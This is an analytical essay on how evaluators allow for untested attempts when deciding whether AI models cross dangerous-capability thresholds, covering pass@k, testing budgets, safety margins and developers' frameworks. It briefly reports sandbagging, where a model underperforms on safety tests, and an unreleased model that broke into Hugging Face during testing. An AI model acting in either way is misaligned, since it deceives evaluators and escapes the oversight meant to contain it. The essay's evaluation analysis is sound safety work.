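# Safety margins for untested attempts in AI capability-threshold decisions

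## Attempts, budgets and capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer's safety framework, or a regulator, requires stronger safeguards. Examples include the ability to help people with only basic technical training make a biological weapon, and the ability to break into well-defended computer systems without human guidance. To judge whether a new model has reached such a level, evaluators give it tasks from the domain and count its successes. They can run only a limited number of attempts at each task. Users may run far more after release, so a model that failed all ten attempts in a test may succeed at least once in the next thousand.

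Evaluators therefore have to decide how to account for attempts that nobody ran. One way is to use a safety margin (some documents call it a buffer or headroom), which means treating the threshold as reached before the measured result gets there. The choice between this and other methods depends largely on how a model's success rate changes as the budget increases.

### From test results to a decision

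Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published safety frameworks. The frameworks differ in detail, but they use testing in much the same way, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of common practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The developer names certain capabilities in advance, assesses whether a model has any of them, and uses the answer to decide on safeguards or further development.

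The simplest assessments compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model scores lower on every benchmark, evaluators can usually stop there. Otherwise, they test for a particular skill, such as carrying out laboratory protocols, that experts believe ordinary people lack and would need to cause serious harm. The most demanding assessments simulate a large part of the harmful project, for instance by having novices attempt a harmless substitute, some with the model and some without. Someone then has to turn the numerical results into a yes-or-no decision. The Frontier Model Forum describes this step as a mixture of analysis and expert judgment. It does not settle when a capability is worrying enough to call for new safeguards, leaving that to future work.

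According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that preliminary results for its model Astra were strong enough that it could not rule out its framework's Critical level, and it paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that further evaluations had shown that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI describes a model at that level as one that, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, all without step-by-step human direction.

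That wording doesn't specify a number of attempts. It covers a model that does this in one run out of three and, read literally, a model that needs three thousand runs. Anyone applying the threshold has to choose a number or leave it vague.

### Attempts and budgets

An attempt is one independent run of a model at a task, from a fresh start. Researchers also call it a sample, a rollout or a trajectory. If a model submits an answer, is told it is wrong and tries again within the same run, both submissions count as one attempt.

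The sampling budget is the number of attempts evaluators allow per task and the number of tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) they allow per attempt. The target budget is the sampling budget for which they want their judgment to hold. If a developer wants to know whether a criminal group with a few thousand dollars could get a working exploit out of the model, the target budget is the number of attempts and tokens that money would buy. The unspent budget is the gap between the budget evaluators tested and the target budget.

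Evaluators rarely state a target budget as a number, but their guidance already includes the idea. The Frontier Model Forum advises them to match their effort to what the relevant adversaries could realistically achieve with their resources. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that a low success rate may still matter in practice if the attacker being considered has the resources to keep trying. It also says that if a score is still climbing when the budget runs out, evaluators should report it as a lower bound on what the model can do.

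### pass@k

The standard measure for repeated attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a single task on which each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) adopted the measure from earlier work and gave it the form that most evaluators now use. The paper introduced Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, and printed three sample problems with the model's success rates: 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. At the lowest rate, ten attempts give about a 5% chance of at least one success, and a hundred give 39%.

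In practice nobody knows p. Evaluators have a record of n attempts, of which c succeeded, and the obvious move is to put c/n into the formula in place of p. Chen and colleagues showed that the result is biased. It comes out too low on average, because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p, which means that errors in the estimate of p raise the average failure rate more than they lower it. Their own estimator avoids this by counting combinations:

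pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k recorded attempts that contain no success. Suppose a model succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and we want pass@5. There are 252 ways to pick five attempts from the ten, and 56 of them miss both successes, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Putting 0.2 into the simple formula gives 67%.

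The estimator works only for k up to n, because nobody can pick a group of 1,000 out of 10 recorded attempts. Chen and colleagues ran 200 attempts per problem and reported pass@k for k no higher than 100. Any pass@k figure for k above n is a projection that rests on further assumptions. Singh and Singh (2026) show in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that adding tasks with the same number of attempts each sharpens the estimates up to n, but only more attempts per task extend the range of k that a test covers directly.

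Both formulas also assume that attempts are independent draws from the same distribution. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) restates this condition and adds that n should be reasonably large relative to k for a stable estimate. A test that restarts the model from the same prompt each time satisfies the independence condition well enough. A determined user might instead read the failed runs and change her prompt. Her later attempts would then have a better chance of success than her first ones, so the formulas would understate what she could get.

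For a whole benchmark, evaluators compute pass@k for each task and then take the average. The order matters because tasks vary widely in difficulty. Codex solved 28.8% of its test problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. If every problem had carried the same 28.8% chance, a hundred samples would have solved practically all of them. Instead, Codex solved some problems quickly and others only after many samples, and nearly a third remained unsolved after a hundred. Evaluators can therefore predict little from an average success rate about what a larger budget would achieve. If every task on one benchmark has p = 1%, while on another a tenth of the tasks have p = 10% and the rest have zero, both benchmarks give a score of 1% at one attempt. At a hundred attempts, the first score rises to 63% and the second to 10%.

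In the Codex results, the best sampling temperature (a setting that controls how varied a model's outputs are) depended on k. For one mid-sized model it was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, since variety helps when only one attempt has to succeed. A test tuned for a few attempts may thus be badly tuned for many. Pass@k also assumes that somebody can recognise a success. A version of Codex solved 77.5% of problems within a hundred samples when the problem's own tests picked out the right answer, but only 44.5% when Chen and colleagues had to choose one sample by the model's own confidence. The first number is often the relevant one for an attacker, who can see whether an exploit has opened the system. In areas where success is slow or dangerous to check, pass@k overstates what the model can do in practice.

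### More attempts and longer attempts

A sampling budget has two dimensions, the number of attempts and the length of each. An evaluator can use ten million tokens for one long attempt or ten short ones, and these options have different benefits.

A longer attempt lets the model do work that doesn't fit into a shorter one, such as exploring a system or recovering from a mistake halfway through. If a task needs two million tokens and the cap is one million, p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is zero however many times the evaluator restarts. More attempts give the model fresh starts, which help because a model that has adopted a bad idea often sticks with it and uses any further tokens on it.

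In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger token budgets than usual. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the cap from one million to ten million tokens per attempt increased scores by about 12 percentage points on average, though the gain varied widely between models. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark that evaluators already run with generous caps, raising the cap from 16 million to 30 million added 0.3 points. Most attempts on both benchmarks ended for reasons other than running out of tokens. In runs without feedback on whether answers were correct, more than nine in ten on each benchmark stopped because the model kept submitting the same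 answer.

The same team then split a fixed token total across several attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, one attempt with five million tokens succeeded 41.7% of the time, while ten attempts sharing the same total produced at least one success 60.6% of the time. On FrontierMath the gain was much smaller, from 62.5% to 65.3%, and it appeared only when the total was close to ten million tokens, because below that each of the ten attempts was too short to make progress. The gain from splitting shrank with newer models on all five benchmarks in the comparison. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6) did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, though I would not rely heavily on that result because it comes from twelve problems.

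A budget given only as a total number of tokens is incomplete. Evidence that scores rise with longer attempts is not evidence about the results of a thousand attempts.

### Ten attempts against a thousand

Suppose a framework set its threshold in numbers, and said that a model has the dangerous capability if it has a 50% chance of at least one success within 1,000 attempts at a certain task. (The figures are invented, to make the arithmetic easy.) Take a model exactly at the threshold. Its success rate per attempt solves

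1 − (1 − p)^1000 = 0.5,

which gives p = 1 − 0.5^(1/1000), or about 0.07%. Now an evaluator with a small budget gives it ten attempts. The chance that all ten fail is (1 − p)^10, which equals 0.5^(1/100), or 99.3%.

A model with no capability would fail all ten attempts 100% of the time, so the test hardly distinguishes the two. The last column shows that the test works only somewhat better for a model well past the threshold.

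| Attempts in the test | Chance of no success, model exactly at the threshold | Chance of no success, model with ten times that success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.3% | 93.3% |
| 100 | 93.3% | 49.9% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.1% |

The model in the last column would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts 99.9% of the time, but ten attempts would still usually produce no successes. The evaluator would need about 4,300 attempts, more than four times the target budget, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from the model at the threshold.

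With no successes in ten attempts, the estimator returns zero for every k up to ten and has no value for k = 1,000, so it doesn't help here. In the rare test where one of the ten attempts succeeded, the evaluator would estimate a success rate of 10%, more than a hundred times too high. At 95% confidence, ten failures rule out only success rates above roughly 26%, and a model at 26% would be hundreds of times past this threshold.

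A larger set of tasks can make up for having few attempts at each task only if the tasks are equally hard for the model. With a hundred tasks of exactly this difficulty and ten attempts at each, the evaluator makes a thousand attempts and has an even chance of seeing at least one success. But if the model's ability is concentrated in a few of the tasks, most of those attempts go to tasks on which it has no chance.

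### Why budget goes unspent

The obvious remedy is to run more attempts, but money is one reason evaluators don't. The best public cost figures come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project that runs AI agents (models that use tools to work through a task in many steps) on a common set of benchmarks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) reported 21,730 attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or a little under two dollars per attempt. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), which included runs the project had added since, reported a total of about $46,000 for 242 passes of an agent through a benchmark, or roughly $190 per pass.

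Costs vary widely around the average. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a community article on the AI-hosting site, gives a range of $7.80 to $2,829 for a single pass through GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. One evaluation on PaperBench, in which an agent has to replicate twenty machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500. HAL's $40,000 paid for one pass per combination of model and benchmark. The article multiplies that figure by eight to estimate that eight passes would cost around $320,000. By the same calculation, a thousand passes would cost $40 million.

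An attacker needs to spend much less than an evaluator. At HAL's average price, a thousand attempts at one task cost about $1,800, which many individuals could pay. The evaluator doesn't know which task the attacker will choose and has to cover them all, so a thousand attempts at each of a hundred tasks cost about $180,000 per model. These amounts are rough, since long cyber tasks cost far more per run than most of HAL's, but the ratio between them depends only on the number of tasks.

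Evaluations usually make far fewer than a thousand attempts per task. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark of command-line work, has 89 tasks and gives each agent five attempts at each, or 445 runs per agent. McFadyen and colleagues also ran five attempts per task under each of their conditions, and spent their budget on longer attempts instead. The available ways to economise don't suit this problem. For agent benchmarks, Hugging Face reports savings of two to three and a half times from keeping only the tasks that earlier agents solved between 30% and 70% of the time. This preserves the ranking of agents but removes the tasks on which success is rare, which are the ones where unspent budget could change a threshold decision.

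Money does not remove every limit on testing. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that outside researchers often share a single connection to an unreleased model with other testers, and that they hit its usage cap before they can run large evaluations. Some unnamed testers said they now get days where they used to get weeks. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, said these limits exist because companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them.

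Published access periods fit that account. According to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list published by the blogger miclchen, the UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The longest recent period on the list is the four weeks between METR's first access to GPT-5 and the model's release in August 2025. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. An AI model compiled the list and miclchen only spot-checked it, so individual entries may be wrong, and the lengths of many evaluations were never disclosed.

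A short testing window limits the number of attempts at each task. If the connection supports twenty two-hour runs at a time, eight days of work around the clock allow 1,920 runs, or about nineteen attempts at each of a hundred tasks. Repeating faulty runs or trying a second prompt reduces that number. Developers' own staff are less constrained because they don't depend on outside access, but they too work to a release date. According to the Frontier Model Forum, testing a specific dangerous skill in a model near a threshold usually takes between a few days and a couple of weeks.

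### Four ways to allow for the missing attempts

An evaluator can set a fixed margin below the threshold and treat a model as having reached the threshold once its score falls within that margin. She can test at several budgets, plot the score against the compute used (a capability curve), and extrapolate to the target budget. She can work out what a real user could afford to spend and test at that budget. Or the developer can treat the threshold as reached until tests rule it out. OpenAI did something close to this in August 2026, when it tightened its controls on Astra before deciding whether the model had crossed the threshold.

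## Fixed margins in safety frameworks

A fixed margin is a distance below the threshold that the developer chooses before testing starts. Suppose a framework sets the threshold at solving 50% of a set of hacking tasks within ten attempts each, and the margin at 15 percentage points. The developer then has to act at a score of 35%, called the alert level. A model that solves 40% gets stronger safeguards, and nobody has to debate after the test whether 40% is close enough to the threshold to require them.

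Developers can also measure the margin in training compute or in time. With a compute margin, a model counts as safe only if a model trained with several times as much compute would still fall short of the threshold. With a time margin, it counts as safe only if nobody expects it to reach the threshold before the next round of tests. A margin in points on a score allows for noisy results and clumsy prompting, while a margin in compute or time allows for progress between tests. Missing attempts are a separate problem, since they can make a model look weak even when the prompts are good and the model never changes.

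### The case for choosing the number in advance

Evaluators often get their results close to a planned release, when many people in the company want to ship the model. If the margin is left to judgment, each of them can find a reason to read a borderline score generously. A margin that the company has already published leaves less room for this, because anyone who wants a smaller one has to ask for a policy change, which other people will notice.

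A fixed margin is also easy to check. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and listed where it had fallen short (Anthropic, 2026). Staff had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. In one domain, they had not designed the tests to establish the margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and that may be right, but it could identify them because the policy set specific numbers instead of requiring only "regular" testing.

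Vaguer wording is harder for a reviewer to check. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, the company could deploy a model with its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), provides for an outside reviewer to check about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the outcomes were good. A reviewer with that brief could confirm that a score was 16 points below a threshold but could do little to judge whether that was far enough.

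In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling out the threshold was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. A fixed margin would have settled in advance what to do with an ambiguous result, though it would not have made the model's abilities easier to measure.

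A margin can also help when evaluators don't know what they got wrong. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on an unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face during testing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Although his explanation did not concern the number of attempts, a rule that counts models as dangerous somewhat early gives some protection against underestimates in general, if the margin is large enough.

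The protection is weaker if the developer can still choose how many attempts the model gets. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt on each of the hacking tasks above would solve about 40% of them with ten attempts per task, which is above the 35% alert level, but only about 23% with five. Halving the attempts lowers the score by more than the whole margin. A framework that fixes the margin therefore has to fix the number of attempts as well, or people who dislike a result can argue about that number instead.

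### Anthropic's 6× buffer

Anthropic's first policy, version 1.0 of September 2023, used a 6× buffer in effective training compute between a model and the threshold. Effective compute accounts for both the amount of computation and the efficiency of the training methods. In an example from Anthropic's current policy, tripling both gives nine times the effective compute. The 2023 methodology also included using 1% of compute for elicitation, the effort to get a model to perform as well as it can.

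To apply the buffer, an evaluator has to predict how a model with six times the effective compute would score, based on the models she has, because she usually doesn't have the larger one to test. According to the October 2024 review, Anthropic's techniques could not make these predictions confidently. In the domain where the tests had not been designed for the purpose, the company relied on what it had observed so far and on rough forecasts. It thought this acceptable while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need quantitative predictions later.

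According to the same review, some of the tests lacked basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-N, in which evaluators run N attempts and keep the best one. Anthropic thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low and said it had begun to track such gaps. A test without best-of-N leaves out what a user can achieve just by asking again. The 6× buffer was meant to allow for a more capable model, not for repeated attempts with the same one.

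Anthropic removed the buffer in version 2.0, in October 2024. It instead required evaluators to match the effort they would expect from potential adversaries, and to estimate informally how further scaling and research would change the results. It also replaced prespecified evaluations with an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from the thresholds. The company explained that specific methods go out of date, that predefined tests can miss new risks or be too cautious, and that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

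That last reason is weaker than it looks. If nobody can say how large a buffer should be, nobody can say with confidence that a model is sufficiently far from a threshold, because that also requires deciding how much distance is enough. The better argument for Anthropic's change is that a precise figure can give false assurance. Staff who have established a 6× buffer may feel that they have dealt with the uncertainty, even though the buffer covers only one source of it. An instruction to match an adversary's effort at least directs their attention to what users will do with the model.

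The 6× figure lasted about thirteen months. Under the current procedure, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, the board approves them, and the company publishes the new version with a record of the changes by the day it takes effect. So a company would find it hard to lower a number in its voluntary policy in the week before a release, but it can still remove the number between releases.

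### The frameworks now

Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has no numerical margin and does not mention attempts or tokens. Anthropic describes its thresholds in words and recommends that a developer whose model has reached one make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has reached a threshold. It also acknowledges that a drawback of relying on arguments is that companies may differ a great deal on what makes a good risk assessment.

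Two of the thresholds do mention resources. The one for novel chemical and biological weapons concerns a well-resourced team, and a footnote gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. The one for automated research and development can be met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers for at most five times what they cost. This roughly limits the number of attempts. In an invented example, a researcher does a job for $1,000 and each model attempt costs $20, so the model could make up to 250 attempts and stay within the limit. Anthropic does not do this calculation in the policy.

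OpenAI's main text is version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit European and Californian rules, and stated that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. Constantin reported that OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because the framework no longer fitted the systems the company was building. When OpenAI classed Astra as Critical two weeks later, it still linked to the April 2025 version. It does not appear to have published the rewrite by 18 November, when it issued *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement of its safety practices from research to release.

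In its 2025 framework, OpenAI sets two levels for each type of risk. A model at the High level significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and a model at the Critical level opens new ones. The framework describes both levels mostly in words. OpenAI aims to measure "the full extent of model capabilities". This standard is demanding, and it has no natural stopping point for repeated attempts because pass@k can keep rising with k.

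The framework has one allowance that resembles a margin. It covers sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in a safety test than it would in real use. If evaluators can't overcome this, OpenAI says they may use a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored without sandbagging. The bound is expressed as a test result, and OpenAI has to choose it. A developer could treat missing attempts the same way, by using an upper bound on what the model would have scored with a larger budget. It would then need a method for finding that bound, which is harder than writing the rule.

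Numerical margins are hard to add partly because many capability thresholds are qualitative, so there is no score from which to subtract, for example, 15 points. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), nine of the twelve companies with published policies had capability thresholds, but few relied heavily on numbers. The exceptions were xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, which both emphasised quantitative benchmarks. Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds because they offered flexibility while the field was still learning how to assess these risks.

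Graded capability levels can serve partly as a margin. Microsoft sorts capabilities into low, medium, high and critical risk, and OpenAI requires safeguards at High before a model reaches Critical. If a model is more capable than its tests suggested, some safeguards may therefore already be in place. But the distance between levels has no stated size, in attempts or any other unit, so nobody can tell how large a testing error it would cover.

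Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. It defines each one as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable path. According to METR, the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refers to the additional harm expected when people with low to medium resources use the model, compared with a world without generative AI. To set a margin in points, an evaluator would first have to decide what test score corresponds to that much harm, and that score would depend on the sampling budget.

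The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter asks each signatory to define tiers for every systemic risk it identifies. As METR quotes the measure, signatories must define measurable tiers in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The chapter also provides for a safety margin, and a margin needs measurable tiers. But a margin below a tier has a definite meaning only if the signatory states the sampling budget it uses to measure the tier, because scores can change with the number of attempts. In the hacking example, one model scored 40% with ten attempts and 23% with five.

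The table sets out the allowances in Anthropic's and OpenAI's texts.

| Text | Margin and its unit | Uncertainty it covers | Who sizes it | Standard for testing effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0, September 2023 | 6×, in effective training compute | Growth in capability as training scales up | Anthropic, in the policy | 1% of compute for elicitation |
| Anthropic, version 2.0, October 2024 | No number; "sufficiently far" from the threshold | Further scaling and research | Anthropic, case by case | Match the efforts of potential adversaries |
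| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | None | None stated | Nobody | "Significant effort"; no mention of attempts or tokens |
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Upper bound on the test result | Sandbagging | OpenAI, case by case | Measure the full extent of capabilities |

### Does 6× cover the missing attempts?

Anthropic did not design its buffer for untested attempts, but the buffer might have covered them anyway, because more training and more computation at the time of use (inference compute) can partly substitute for each other. If a 6× increase in training had the same effect as a 100× increase in inference compute, a developer that kept the buffer would have had some reason not to worry about the difference between ten attempts and a thousand.

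Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimated the exchange rate between training compute and inference. The post came out of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) but does not necessarily represent MIRI's views. Ruiloba Portilla wanted to see whether heavy use of inference could undermine an international limit on training compute that MIRI researchers had proposed. The post grouped models by training compute, averaged the best scores in each group, and compared how many tokens the groups needed to reach the same score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens to reach 70%, while models trained with a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million.

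The post gives the result as 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference for each order of magnitude of training. Its token counts don't support that figure, because 1.6 million is about 14 times 111,300, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, while 1.4 orders of magnitude would be a factor of 25. Ruiloba Portilla also cites an earlier estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that saving roughly one order of magnitude of training requires between one and two orders of magnitude of inference.

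If s tenfold increases in inference compute can replace one tenfold increase in training compute, a 6× training buffer covers a 6^s-fold increase in inference. Covering a hundredfold increase would require a buffer of 100^(1/s)×.

| Inference steps per training step (s) | Basis | What 6× training is worth in inference | Training buffer needed to cover 100× inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Villalobos and Atkinson, low end | 6× | 100× |
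| 1.16 | Token counts on GPQA Diamond | 8× | 53× |
| 1.4 | Figure stated in the post | 12× | 27× |
| 2.0 | Villalobos and Atkinson, high end | 36× | 10× |

The 6× buffer is too small in every row of the table. For a 6× increase in training compute to equal a 100× increase in inference compute, a tenfold increase in training would have to match about a 370-fold increase in inference (almost 2.6 orders of magnitude), which is well outside the range in either source.

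These numbers are very rough. The figure of 1.16 comes from comparing one pair of groups at one score on one benchmark, and the groups contain different models, so training compute may not explain all of the difference. On a test of reasoning over long documents, Ruiloba Portilla found that the less-trained group needed only about ten times as many tokens, which matches the top row of the table. The data cover training operations, while Anthropic's buffer also included improvements in method. The exchange rate also varies by task. The post compares two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and the larger took nine times as much compute to train. The larger model gained about five times as much score from each additional token on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench. There is no particular reason to expect hacking or laboratory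 work to follow the rate for science questions.

Extra inference also eventually adds very little to scores. Ruiloba Portilla found this plateau in every release period. A small buffer is enough once a model reaches it, because further attempts would barely raise the score. If evaluators knew that a model had plateaued by ten attempts, they could stop worrying about the next 990, but they can't learn this from a fixed margin.

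A bigger problem is that the post measures tokens, not attempts, so evaluators could not convert 6× into a number of attempts even with a precise exchange rate. Success rates are a better starting point for attempts.

The invented threshold from earlier is a 50% chance of at least one success within 1,000 attempts at a task. A model exactly at that threshold succeeds in about 0.07% of its attempts. Suppose the evaluators test with ten attempts and apply the 6× buffer to the results. They pass a model if they expect that a successor with six times the effective compute would still have less than a 50% chance of solving the task within ten attempts. A 50% chance within ten attempts requires a success rate of about 6.7% per attempt. So the buffer is large enough to catch the model at the threshold only if six times the effective compute raises the success rate from 0.07% to at least 6.7%, which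 is about 97 times higher.

That could happen on a task where the model is just beginning to acquire the skill. On a task where its success rate grows slowly with training, a 6× increase might only double that rate, and the buffer would fall far short. The answer depends on the task and the model, and a fixed factor of six doesn't account for either.

A margin in percentage points would be hard to use. The model at the threshold has a 0.7% chance of solving the task within ten attempts, so an evaluator who took the 50% figure as her threshold and tested with ten attempts would have to set the alert level at 0.7%, a margin of 49.3 points. A single success in a modest number of tests would then trigger the stronger safeguards, and she would need a very large number of tests to show that a model was below the alert level.

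She also could not choose one number of points for every benchmark. In the earlier example, two benchmarks each had a score of 1% at a single attempt, but at a hundred attempts one rose to 63% and the other to 10%. The first would need a margin of 62 points and the second a margin of 9, and she could not tell them apart by their single-attempt scores. Evaluators could find the right margin by first measuring how success varies across tasks and budgets, but they would then be estimating a capability curve, and the margin would no longer be fixed.

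### Gains after release

A margin that was large enough on the day of release may later become too small. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines "non-model gains", which are capability improvements that don't come from a better underlying model. It distinguishes gains from using more computation on each problem, from the system around the model (such as tools and prompting methods), and from access to restricted assets like classified data. In the paper's example of an AI hacking agent, the surrounding system helps the model recognise weaknesses, and more computation lets it search many databases and try many exploits.

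Some of these gains are small enough for a modest margin to cover. Goemans and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2 outperformed Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on a series of benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. A 6× buffer would cover that increase at any of the exchange rates in the table above. Other gains are much larger, and the same paper cites research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would. Few people have such data, so this figure matters mainly for governments and anyone who steals it from them. Prompting methods and tools are a more general problem because, as the paper points out, they spread freely once people know about them.

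Developers' own discoveries can also be worth more than a whole buffer. According to Ruiloba Portilla, the reasoning models that OpenAI introduced in late 2024 did as well on certain benchmarks as ordinary models of similar scale would have done with ten times the training compute. Users could not have applied that change to a model they already had, because it involved new training, but it shows that one advance can be worth more than 6×.

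The usual reply is that a margin only has to last until the next test, when evaluators can try the new methods on the old model and measure its distance from the threshold again. If better tools and prompts improved a released model as much as tripling its effective training compute every year, a 6× margin would last about twenty months. If the improvement were tenfold a year, it would last about nine months. Testing every six months would be often enough in both cases.

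Anthropic's policy has always included a schedule of this kind. The policy set the interval at three months in 2023, and changed it in 2024 to six months of accumulated improvements or a fourfold increase in effective compute. Anthropic now promises a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models, so older models are reviewed again. It publishes an additional analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or when it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. A new prompting method that makes an old model more dangerous does not by itself require an additional analysis, so Anthropic could wait until the next report, up to six months later, to cover it.

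The reply works best when improvement is gradual and the developer can still act on what it learns. A tenfold gain a week after a test would exceed a 6× margin. And if the developer has published the model's weights, anyone can run a copy, so the developer can't withdraw the model even if a later test shows that it has crossed the threshold.

Testing more often can also make each test less thorough. Anthropic lengthened its interval in 2024 because the three-month schedule had led teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive tests and better methods. For example, a team that can run 400 attempts per task each year could run 100 every three months or 200 every six months. Testing every three months would catch new methods sooner, but each test would be less likely to detect rare successes.

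Re-testing doesn't address the attempts that were missing from the start. Users can make those attempts on the day of release, before anyone has invented a better prompt. If evaluators re-test every three months with ten attempts per task, the gap between their attempts and users' attempts stays nearly the same each time. If they pool the results, they have eighty attempts per task after two years, but a model exactly at the hypothetical threshold would still fail all eighty about 95% of the time.

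## Measuring how scores rise with budget and projecting further

Evaluators can measure how much a particular model gains from a larger budget instead of choosing a margin in advance. They run the model at several budgets and plot its scores as a capability curve. The model needs a large allowance for longer attempts if its score is still climbing steeply at fifty million tokens per attempt, but little if its score barely changes between one million and fifty million.

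Supporters of this approach differ on how far along the curve to measure. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wants to find the budget beyond which extra compute no longer lets a model complete harder tasks. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, wants evaluators to project the curve beyond the budgets they test. Both are mainly concerned with longer attempts rather than a larger number of attempts.

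### Raising the budget until reach stops growing

AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes the institute's ongoing work to define "minimum informative budgets". The idea is to check whether a model's reach, meaning the hardest tasks it can solve, has stopped rising with more compute. A low score is much better evidence that the model can't do the work when the budget is above this minimum, because below it the model may only have run out of tokens.

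AISI has not published a formula, but McFadyen and colleagues used definitions that could serve as one. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two independent attempts, which excludes lucky one-off successes. They also measured how steeply each curve was rising at the largest budget tested:

slope = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log10(2).

They called the remaining growth weak if the slope was under 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, meaning that the last doubling of the budget added less than about 0.3 points. With 100 tasks and five attempts at each, one success gained in that doubling adds 0.2 points, so growth counts as weak with one such success but not with two. On a set of twelve problems, like their FrontierMath sample, a single such success adds 1.7 points, which is enough to exceed the threshold. A rule like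 this needs many attempts before anyone should base a safety decision on it.

The definition of reach also excludes tasks that a model solves only occasionally. Suppose a model solves a task in 5% of its attempts. The chance that it succeeds at least twice in five attempts is about 2%, so evaluators would nearly always place the task beyond its reach. Yet a user who made a hundred attempts would have a 99% chance of solving it. Reach can therefore stop growing as attempts get longer even though repeated attempts would still solve more tasks, so a minimum informative budget found this way only indicates how many tokens to allow per attempt.

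A curve can also flatten because of how evaluators set up the test. McFadyen and colleagues warn that limits on time or turns can produce a plateau that has nothing to do with the model. If evaluators stop an agent after 200 turns, and it has used four million tokens by then, its curve will be flat from four million tokens onwards, even if it could have scored higher with more turns.

Even with a good definition, the plateau may appear only at a very large token budget. On cyber and software engineering tasks, AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises with the time a skilled person would take. Very roughly, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions and a week-long task takes billions. Scores on tests with longer tasks will therefore tend to level off at larger budgets, and evaluators need long tasks to simulate a serious attack. AISI also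 cites MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. One recent model used up to a billion tokens on it to make progress that earlier models could not.

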